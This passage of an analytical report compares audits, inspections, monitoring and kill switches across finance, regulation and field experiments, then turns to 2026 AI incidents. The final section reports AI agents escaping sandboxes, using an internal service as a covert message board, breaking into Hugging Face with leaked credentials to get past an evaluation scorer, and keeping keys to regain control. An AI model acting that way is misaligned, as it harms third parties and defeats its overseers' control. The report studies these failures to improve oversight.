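The European Union has detailed rules for automated trading in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, and Britain kept a version of them after leaving the EU. Like the American rule, the regulation combines periodic review with live controls. Each year, a trading firm must assess its systems and controls and write a validation report, which internal auditors examine and senior managers approve. The firm must also monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event, and have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every trading venue. Compliance staff must be able to use this function or have direct contact at all times with someone who can.

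Citigroup's trading system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds, but the desk covering for the usual monitoring team did not escalate them. The usual team was on leave and had handed over at 08:48, eight minutes before the order went in. As the market fell, the covering desk's staff phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find out why, although the alerts were available in their own monitoring tool.

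Another team monitored trading for signs of market disorder. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

By then the trader had dealt with the problem. At 09:07 the trader was looking at the desk's overall risk, saw a large and growing position that should not have been there, and found the mistake. It took several attempts to cancel the order, which stopped at 09:10:30. If it had run until the email at 09:31, and losses had continued at the same average rate of about $3.5 million a minute, Citigroup would have lost roughly another $70 million.

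The automatic controls did far better than the people monitoring them, but one was weaker than it should have been. This control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far since the order began. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, because markets were volatile at the start of the Covid pandemic, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. At 5%, it would have suspended more of the orders. As NASA had done with its limits on O-ring damage, staff relaxed the threshold for a reason that seemed sensible at the time, and the new value became normal.

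### Four years of warnings at Citigroup

Unlike the Nimrod's safety case, which was wrong about the aircraft, Citigroup's internal audits were often right about its trading controls. In 2018 auditors tested 19 controls on the desk that later made the mistake and judged 79% of them effective. In November 2020 they tested 31 controls, 28 of which were manual, and judged only 61% of the 31 effective.

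An audit of related trading desks in August 2020 came even closer to identifying the problem. The auditors found that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks, including in the system the trader would use in 2022. They warned that mistaken orders could get through and disrupt the market.

The Prudential Regulation Authority was also repeatedly criticising Citigroup. In August 2020 it wrote to trading firms about the importance of automated blocks on large trades and asked them to assess themselves. Citigroup replied in March 2021 that it had weaknesses in all 11 areas the regulator had raised, and listed 59 actions to correct them. That November the regulator told the firm its controls still fell short.

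One earlier, smaller accident happened in May 2021, when Citigroup's software sent an exchange more than a million orders for one share, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed before Citigroup did. Months earlier, the firm's technicians had switched off some duplicate checks, and a software bug had disabled the control that should have caught repeated orders. The staff monitoring the algorithm relied on alerts from that control, so they saw nothing wrong.

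The records of the controls were also unreliable. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders on another desk changed a limit in their quoting system about 985 times without the required approval. An outside review later found that some controls in the order system were missing from the firm's inventory. An auditor who relied on the inventory could not have known which limits were in force.

The Prudential Regulation Authority acknowledged that Citigroup had fixed a significant majority of the problems from its internal reports by the end of May 2022, which suggests the firm did not ignore its auditors. Acting on the finding about overrides might not have prevented the mistake, because a manager who reviews overrides the next day cannot stop an order that takes effect in seconds. The most useful fix was a hard block on the total, and Citigroup had already had one in New York for nine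 years.

The two British regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million, after a 30% discount for settling. Their notices are unusually good evidence about audits because they describe what auditors found before the failure. But the regulators chose those findings to support a penalty.

### Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

Citigroup could easily absorb a loss of $48 million, but Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, had weaknesses that destroyed it. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next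 day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

The Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank, and in April 2023 Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the bank's failure. When the bank collapsed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Fed calls these findings "matters requiring attention", or "matters requiring immediate attention" if they are more urgent. In 2022, supervisors began drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to repairing its risk management, but they had not finished it when the bank failed more than seven months later.

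Silicon Valley Bank had internal limits on interest-rate risk too. When its model showed a breach of one, managers changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their money in the bank. This lowered the reported risk without changing the bonds or the deposits, which shows that a risk limit is of little use when the people it restrains can choose how the risk is measured.

Barr blamed the bank's managers first, but he also blamed supervisors for not forcing them to fix the problems quickly enough. He thought a policy shift under his predecessor had led staff to gather more evidence before they acted. The NRC staff similarly wanted proof at Davis-Besse. Barr had an interest in blaming the earlier policy, since he had been in charge of supervision for the last eight months before the bank failed.

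The 31 findings can also support a different criticism, that the Fed's supervisors were quite willing to record weaknesses but focused too much on the wrong ones. From 2020 onwards, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they made no formal finding about it until November 2022. In the meantime, they wrote up many problems with governance and internal controls.

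### The Federal Reserve's new principles for bank supervision

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, has tried to redirect the Fed's examiners. In *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, a memo the Fed released in November 2025, Aiken and Williams (2025) told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to devote "excessive attention" to processes, procedures and documentation that pose no material risk to a bank.

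The memo also changed how the Fed closes a finding. If a bank's internal audit department has a satisfactory rating, examiners should rely on it to confirm that the bank has fixed the problem. They should then close the finding without waiting to see whether the fix lasts, and monitor the fix afterwards.

The April 2026 revision, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), set higher thresholds for action. To issue a finding on safety grounds, examiners had to determine that the problem would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's financial condition, or had already caused such harm. For formal enforcement against an unsafe practice, both the probability and the harm had to be "abnormal", meaning substantially higher than significant. If a bank found a serious problem itself and promptly began a reasonable repair, examiners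 would normally record only a non-binding observation. On 24 September, the Federal Reserve replaced the April text with another *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026).

Bowman said the approach was about "sharpening" focus, "not about narrowing" it (Federal Reserve, 2025). Patomak's *Vice Chair Bowman Elaborates on Supervisory Priorities and Examination Approach* reports that she has also said banks should still deal with material non-financial risks, such as cybersecurity. Banking trade groups praised the change, and Sweet (2025) reported that Barr criticised it. In a speech quoted in Fortune's *Fed wins banking industry praise for new guidelines*, Barr warned of pressure to weaken supervision in ways that would "make it harder for examiners to act before it is too late".

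The Silicon Valley Bank case partly supports each of the two positions. One of the April version's examples of a loss that would clearly count as significant harm was a loss that left a bank short of the "well capitalized" standard when its assets were valued at current prices. Silicon Valley Bank's unrealised losses on bonds were nearly as large as its capital by the end of 2022, so an examiner using this test would have had strong grounds to act on the bank's main problem months before it failed.

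But the same document told examiners not to require banks to place assets with the Fed in advance as collateral for emergency loans. Silicon Valley Bank had done too little of this and could not raise enough cash in time on its last day. Examiners must also estimate the probability and severity of harm before they issue a finding. This is easier for falling bond prices than for a weak risk department, which may not cause a loss for years. Under the April text, though, examiners needed only enough evidence to make the estimate plausible.

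Barr's concern applies more strongly to trading controls. Citigroup's $48 million loss was far too small to threaten the bank, so an American examiner who found a similar gap beforehand would have had to base the argument on the possible loss from a much larger mistaken order. That argument would be reasonable but harder to support with figures. Examiners can still act on a violation of law without meeting the safety test.

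Relying on internal auditors is also risky. Citigroup's auditors found real weaknesses that an outsider might have missed, while Knight's reviewers approved controls that could not stop the router. An examiner who reads only the internal auditors' confirmation that a problem is fixed may not be able to tell whether their review was sound. The April version dropped the instruction to monitor a repair after closing the finding. It told examiners to issue a new finding if the repair did not last, but they can do so only if someone notices that it has failed.

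Supporters think that closing findings quickly will make the remaining ones more effective. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), from a law firm that advises banks, supports prompt closure partly because it would avoid the build-up of unresolved findings seen in the 2023 failures. Prompt closure would help if banks had fixed the problems and the Fed was slow to recognise it, but at Silicon Valley Bank many of the problems remained.

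The number of open findings has already fallen. American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports that Fed supervisors closed or downgraded "a number of" findings to fit the new principles, although the total was falling substantially anyway. As with the NRC's rare shutdown orders, the count alone doesn't show whether anyone is safer. Comparing banks under lighter and closer supervision gives better evidence of whether supervision prevents failures.

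### New guidance on banks' models

American regulators have made a similar change to their guidance on models, the calculations banks use, for example, to decide who gets a loan or to estimate how much they could lose if interest rates rise. Silicon Valley Bank's treatment of its deposits shows why regulators care about these models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

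Examiners will not criticise a bank just for departing from the new guidance, as KPMG (2026) explains. They will criticise it if poor management of a model contributes to an unsafe practice or a violation of law. Banks should therefore be less tempted to produce model documents only to satisfy an examiner. However, they also have one less reason to document a model properly before anything goes wrong, and an examiner may need those documents to discover that the model is unsafe.

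The agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving". An opinion piece in American Banker objects that this leaves bankers to work out many of the risks for themselves, especially with agents. There is a reasonable case for waiting, since detailed guidance could soon be out of date and banks might keep following it. The agencies said they would ask for information about banks' use of AI models. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

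## Measured effects of audits, inspections, monitoring and stopping

An accident that an auditor prevents produces no accident report. To find out how often checks prevent harm, researchers therefore need to compare similar sites that inspectors or auditors treated differently, ideally because of a lottery. Regulators seldom choose at random which airlines or reactors to check, so the best experiments come from outside aviation, nuclear power and finance, mainly from pollution control in India and workplace safety in the United States.

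### Changing who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The system has strong safeguards on paper. For example, an audit firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certification for a false report.

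Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 factories, mostly in textiles, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
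- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated some of the readings there too, without telling the auditors beforehand. For particulates (fine dust in chimney smoke), auditors had reported that 93% of the factories were within the legal limit and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it, but the repeat readings showed that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

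Many of the auditors probably did not take all the required measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost an estimated 40,000 rupees.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' incentives rather than a better choice of auditors.

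About six months after the last audits, the factories under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and was concentrated among the dirtiest factories, which face the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, which falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings.

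Duflo and colleagues introduced the rules as a package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A factory can still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats the readings. If factories choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when someone occasionally repeats the readings.

The evidence about individual parts of the new rules is weaker. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, but only at the factories under the new rules. At factories under the old rules, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a repeat visit.

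Factories knew the audit dates in advance under both systems, and only the checks on the auditors were unannounced. Surprise visits to the factories therefore cannot explain the improvement.

### Extra inspections chosen by lottery

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment that the same researchers ran in Gujarat at the same time. They had the regulator double its inspection rate at some factories and assign the extra inspections at random. These factories complied only slightly more than the others.

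The regulator's counts of inspections and citations would have made the programme look like a success. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that factories in the programme were more than twice as likely to be inspected, and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to identify the extreme polluters, whose emissions were five times the limit.

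Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra inspections went to the wrong factories. Inspectors normally decide where to go. Half of the factories get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Using a mathematical model of the regulator's choices, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about how much each factory polluted.

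Random inspections appear to have worked better in California. Between 1996 and 2006, the state's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones, all with a single site and at least ten employees. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, and that the improvement lasted at least five years.

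The researchers counted insurance claims for workplace injuries rather than relying on the injury logs that employers must keep. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and tell the firm to improve them, so a firm can look more dangerous after an inspection just because it records more of its injuries.

They found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put firms out of business, but the estimated effect on sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8% or a rise of 9%.

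A Department of Labor review classed the study as non-experimental, although Levine had compared it to a clinical trial. The inspection agency had picked firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it picked from. They had to find their own comparison firms, some of which the agency may have selected but never inspected. The reviewers therefore rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as "moderate".

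The same three researchers later solved this problem with a larger study. OSHA, the federal safety agency, had used a lottery to choose which of the most hazardous workplaces to inspect, and this time the researchers knew which workplaces had been in it. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, reports results for 13,251 workplaces. Those that OSHA selected had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work over the year of the inspection and the next three. If inspections had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard.

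The true effect of an inspection may be somewhat larger, because OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the workplaces it had selected and did inspect about a quarter of those it had not selected within three years. Adjusting only for the missed inspections raises the estimated reduction to 4%, or 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so if the effect is real, the agency spent about $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented.

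An effect of 3% or 4% is probably a better guide than the 9.4% from California, because the federal study was much larger and had a properly random comparison. But its injury data came from OSHA, and if those data depended on employers' logs, better record-keeping after inspections could have hidden part of the benefit.

### Monitoring with and without penalties

A sensor in a factory's chimney can take readings all year, not just during the few hours an inspector is there. *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such sensors reduce pollution, in a study of 373 industrial plants in Surat, most of them in textiles. A lottery assigned 141 plants to install sensors early and send their readings to the regulator. The comparison group was 139 plants due to install them later.

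Each week the regulator used the readings to identify the five plants with the worst emissions. It sent a text message and an email in a plant's first week on the list, sent a letter after two consecutive weeks and held a meeting after three. After four weeks in a row, inspectors visited and took a manual sample from the chimney. The regulator could punish a plant only on the basis of that sample, not the sensor's readings.

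Average particulate concentrations across the plants fell 45% during the study, from 338 to 185 milligrams per cubic metre. The plants that sent readings to the regulator ended up about as clean as those that did not. Concentrations at the monitored plants were an estimated 20 milligrams per cubic metre lower, with a margin of error of about 56 either way. Without a comparison group, someone might have credited the sensors with the whole 45% fall.

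This margin is too wide to rule out a useful effect. Readings varied far more between plants than the researchers had assumed when planning the study. By the end, 40% of the comparison plants had also installed sensors, which may have changed how they behaved even though none was sending data. Site visits began only in September 2018, three months before the final survey started. However, surveyors who repeatedly scored the darkness of each plant's smoke from outside also found no difference. That estimate was more precise, although smoke colour is only a rough guide to pollution.

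The sensors had an earlier problem like the one with auditors. Someone has to calibrate a sensor against a manual measurement before its readings mean anything. In 2017 the regulator found that when plants arranged their own calibration, the sensors showed less pollution than earlier inspections had suggested. Independent calibration then showed that emissions were much higher. Sensors that report continuously can be wrong the whole time, so someone has to audit them too.

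A later experiment in Surat attached penalties to the sensor readings. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) covers 318 large coal-burning plants that the regulator had told to install sensors. A lottery put 162 plants into a new market for pollution permits, and the other 156 stayed under the old rules. The regulator capped the total particulates that plants in the market could emit and issued tradable permits up to that amount. After each period of four to six weeks, a plant faced a fine if its sensor showed more pollution than its permits covered.

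The plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the others. They held enough permits 99% of the time, perhaps because the regulator had fined a couple of plants in the first period. Under the old rules, officials could use sensor readings to decide where to inspect, but not as legal grounds for a penalty.

Sensors alone cannot explain this result, because both groups were supposed to have them. But the market did more than change the penalties. The cap turned out to be stricter than the old rules, and the regulator tightened it further after seeing that permits were cheap. Trading also let plants that could cut pollution cheaply do more of the cutting. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that this made a given level of pollution control 11% cheaper. Sensor readings seem to have reduced pollution when they determined what a plant had to pay. The experiment didn't measure how much of the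 reduction the fines would have achieved without the cap and trading.

### A region that lost its bank supervisors

An office move in 1983 created an accidental experiment on financial supervision. The federal agency that supervised American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, moved a regional office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff didn't move with it, so for a time the associations in that region had far fewer supervisors but followed the same rules.

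Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared savings and loan associations that had lost their supervisors with associations elsewhere. The first group took more risks and later failed more often and at greater cost. Because the rules had not changed, the study separates the effect of supervision from that of regulation.

The finding on risk-taking is more convincing than the one on failures, because the 1986 collapse in oil prices damaged the Texas economy and would have ruined some lenders there under any supervisor. Many savings and loans at the time also had little of their owners' money left to lose, which gave them an unusually strong reason to gamble. A healthier bank might gamble less when its examiners leave. The study also measures the effect of losing supervisors, whereas Silicon Valley Bank had supervisors who saw problems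 and acted slowly.

### Why audited airlines look safer

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs a safety audit called IOSA. Airlines that pass join a public registry, and IATA requires its members to be on it. IATA has regularly reported that registered airlines have fewer accidents per flight than unregistered ones. The audit could produce this correlation without preventing any accidents.

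Suppose there are 100 airlines with equal numbers of flights. Sixty are well run and have one accident per million flights, and 40 are badly run and have four. Fifty of the well-run airlines join the registry, but only ten of the badly run ones do, because the others expect to fail or don't want to pay. The registered airlines will have 1.5 accidents per million flights and the unregistered ones 3.25, so the registry appears to have more than halved the accident rate, even though the audit changed nothing in this example.

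Levine describes a more extreme version of this problem in an American scheme that rewards workplaces for good safety management. A workplace must have a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in. Suppose 100 firms adopt the scheme's methods and the methods are useless. Some will have fewer injuries over the next two years by luck, and only those can join. Members will then have below-average injury rates and appear to have improved since adopting the methods.

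IOSA selects airlines less directly on their accident records, but comparing registered airlines with others is still unfair, because registered airlines may also have newer aircraft, richer owners and stricter national regulators. A better study would follow each airline before and after its first audit and compare it with similar airlines that joined later. Airlines that joined only because IATA required it would be especially useful, since they did not choose to be audited. Even then, serious accidents are so rare that researchers might need many years of data.

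Another way to judge audits is by what the auditors ask companies to fix. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *Audit masquerade*, classified the corrective actions in a collection of safety audit reports that were not specific to aviation, nuclear power or finance. Most of the actions concerned paperwork, and few dealt directly with a serious physical hazard. This fits the complaints about audits at BP's refineries and in the Nimrod inquiry.

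The count doesn't show whether these audits reduced accidents. An instruction to correct a document may matter a great deal if the document shows an electrician which circuit is live. Companies may also repair obvious hazards before the auditor arrives, and those repairs would not appear in the report. But if auditors mostly ask for better documents, a large effect on anything else would be surprising.

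### Whether workers stop unsafe work

Many construction, mining and energy companies tell all their workers that they may stop any job they consider unsafe. Workers with this form of stop authority still depend on the company for their pay. Researchers have mostly studied the policy through interviews and observation, which can show why workers hesitate to stop a job but not how many accidents the policy prevents.

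Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) examined what helps and hinders workers who want to stop a job. Their paper's title, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, describes one of the main deterrents. A worker who stops a job delays colleagues and may have to justify the delay to a supervisor with a deadline. The company's written policy permits the worker to stop but does not remove these deterrents, which are even stronger for a contractor who hopes to be hired again.

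Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, question whether stopping is usually a separate decision. People who notice a danger often change how they do the job. A roofer might wait for the wind to drop, or fetch another ladder, without thinking of this as using their authority to stop work, and a company that counts only formal stops would miss such changes.

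The number of stops is therefore hard to interpret, like the number of NRC shutdown orders. A site with none may be safe, or its workers may be afraid to speak up. A company could learn more by promising to pay contractors for time lost to safety stops at randomly chosen sites, then comparing both injuries and stops with those at its other sites.

### Automatic halts in stock markets

Some stock exchanges have an automatic form of stop authority called a circuit breaker, which suspends trading when prices move too far. The pause gives traders time to check the news and find money. But traders know the threshold in advance and can change their behaviour as prices approach it.

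China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell through both thresholds. It did so again on 7 January, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

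The two thresholds were so close that, once trading resumed after a 5% fall, another fall of about 2% would stop trading until the next day. Anyone who might need to sell had a reason to do so immediately, which pushed prices towards the second threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model in which a halt rule makes prices more volatile near the threshold and makes the market more likely to reach it.

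Two days of trading can't prove that the magnet effect caused the falls. Investors were also worried about China's currency and about the coming end of a ban on large shareholders selling shares. Prices fell sharply again later in January, when there was no circuit breaker.

Experience in the United States suggests that the design of trading halts matters. Trading there stops for 15 minutes after a 7% fall and again after a 13% fall, and it stops for the day after a 20% fall. The first threshold halted trading on four days in March 2020, as Covid spread, but the market didn't reach the second on any of them. The wider gap between thresholds may have given sellers less reason to rush, though the Federal Reserve was also intervening heavily that month.

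Traders can sell early to escape a halt. An approaching shutdown doesn't change how a faulty pump behaves, but it can change what the pump's operators do. They might delay reporting a reading that would start the countdown to a shutdown, or change how they calculate it, as the managers at Silicon Valley Bank did.

### Which features make a difference

The table compares the experiments and the Californian study, which was nearly an experiment. None of them comes from aviation, nuclear power or finance.

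| Intervention | Could a bad result lead to a penalty? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat: auditors assigned, paid centrally and checked | Yes, with the harshest for the worst polluters | Pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower |
| Gujarat: twice as many inspections, with the extra ones random | Yes, with the harshest for the worst polluters | Slightly better compliance |
| Surat: live sensor readings sent to the regulator | Only after a separate manual sample | None detected |
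| Surat: sensor readings tied to permits and fines | Yes, under fixed rules | Emissions 20% to 30% lower |
| California: random workplace inspections | Yes | 9.4% fewer injuries |
| United States: random inspections of hazardous workplaces | Yes | 3% fewer serious injuries, possibly by chance |

The strongest evidence is for the effect of penalties. In Surat, sensors had no detectable effect when the regulator could not punish plants for the readings, but emissions fell when the readings determined fines. Factories in the reformed audits also faced a threat of punishment. In the year before that experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them. These comparisons are between separate experiments, however, and no experiment randomly varied the penalty alone.

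Checks on the auditor also seem important, since the same audit firms reported differently when they knew that someone might repeat their readings. The effect of independence is harder to judge, because the reform in Gujarat made auditors independent of the factories but also changed their pay and had their readings checked. Government inspectors were already independent in that factories did not hire them, yet doubling their visits achieved little, so independence may be necessary but not enough. The same question about independence arises with outside evaluators whom AI companies pay.

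The evidence on random selection conflicts. In Gujarat, inspectors did much better when they chose the factories themselves. In California, injuries fell substantially after random visits, although the agency drew its random sample only from dangerous industries. A regulator could reasonably likewise concentrate on the sites it thinks are dangerous and choose some of its visits at random. Because Davis-Besse also had good ratings, the regulator should make a few random visits to sites it trusts as well.

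These studies are more favourable to audits and inspections than the accident investigations, partly because they measure different things. Researchers can detect a 9% fall in injuries because ordinary injuries, such as cuts and falls, happen often, but reactor meltdowns are too rare for them to measure a similar fall. An inspector who gets a factory to put guards on its saws may do nothing about a rare fault that could destroy the building, and BP's Texas City refinery had a good record on ordinary injuries before its 2005 explosion. The study of savings and loans comes closest to measuring disasters, because enough of these lenders failed for researchers to count.

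## How AI incidents in 2026 were detected and stopped

AI companies have had too few serious incidents for anyone to run comparisons like these. The evidence is a handful of accounts of single incidents, and the company responsible usually wrote the main account. Several accounts from 2026 give dates, and some also give times, so readers can work out how long passed between the fault and the halt.

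Most of these accounts concern AI agents, AI models that carry out tasks by acting on a computer, such as by running programs or opening web pages. Companies usually train and test agents in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off from other systems. The table lists incidents in which agents reached, or allegedly reached, systems their developer had not meant them to reach. A dash means the date is unconfirmed.

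| Incident | Start | Detection | Halt | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | April | – | – | 30 July |
| Message board used by OpenAI's agents in training | 12 May | Late May, by an internal team | 5 July, when responders took the service offline after a crash | August |
| Australian government websites (alleged) | June | – | – | By 16 November |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 8 July, with the break-in from 11 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; 19 July, by an OpenAI security alert | From 19 July, by OpenAI's responders | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
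| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | Within 15 minutes, by an AI monitor | About two and a half hours later, by hand | By 25 September |

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly. The Australian entry comes from a lawsuit by the state of California. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that models made by ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, accessed non-public data on those websites. There have been many other incidents. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, documented dozens across all the major AI companies.

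Both companies had safety policies in force. Anthropic had its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the latter written partly to meet European law. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development if the capability is "Critical". The model mainly responsible for the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. If the 2025 wording still applied and the prototype was below Critical, an auditor could have found OpenAI in full compliance while its agents were breaking into another company. In August, OpenAI accepted that it needed to go beyond the framework.

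### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data. The fullest account is a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

That spring, OpenAI was training several research models. Their agents were supposed to work separately, and many had no internet access. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on an internal service that supplied software packages, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a flaw in the service that let them reach the internet.

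OpenAI had at least three chances to deal with this before the attack:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool reported that something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that its agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.
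- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they had found and let cybersecurity evaluations resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings, but the three cases differ. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Two groups of their colleagues had already seen it. Similarly, word of the rust at Davis-Besse never reached the NRC's specialists.

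The June warning reached people who could recommend a stop two weeks before the break-in. They may have thought that a network scan was normal during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts its staff handled that month, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable their decision was. Stopping one evaluation might not have prevented the attack, because agents in other runs could use the same service, but it would have given staff a reason to find out what else the agents were doing. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

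### The attack and the search for its source

The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to see the models' full ability. It also let some agents work on a task for far longer than its customers can. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck began to look for answers elsewhere.

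On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online and shared them on the board. From 11 July agents used such credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to break in. They ran their own commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from a single server to administrator-level control in several parts of the network in less than 13 hours.

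The agents gained nothing in the evaluation by continuing to attack Hugging Face. Most already had the right answer by cheating, but they had read that the scorer might reject an answer found that way, and they kept attacking to get around this. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found.

OpenAI's records contained clear warnings while this was happening. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another paused for a similar reason until one of the other agents posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI had automated systems that read chains of thought, but it had concentrated them on other uses of its models, so the warnings did little good, like the 97 emails that Knight Capital's staff didn't read.

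Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself. It reported the attack to the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week. OpenAI's detection time alone was longer than the time to serious harm, so a faster decision or shutdown after the alert would not have protected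 Hugging Face.

The shutdown was also slow. OpenAI began stopping runs of the evaluation on 19 July and blocked it entirely the next day. By 23 July staff reported they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July they found another version still in use and shut it down too. Stopping every copy of a model is hard without a reliable list of where the copies are running. Citigroup had a similar problem with its incomplete inventory of trading controls.

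Stopping the agents would not have been enough to reach a safe state, because they had stored secret keys that later agents could use. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found the keys and used them to regain administrator control of the package service. OpenAI had to rebuild the affected systems as well as stop the models.

### What the outside reviewers could check

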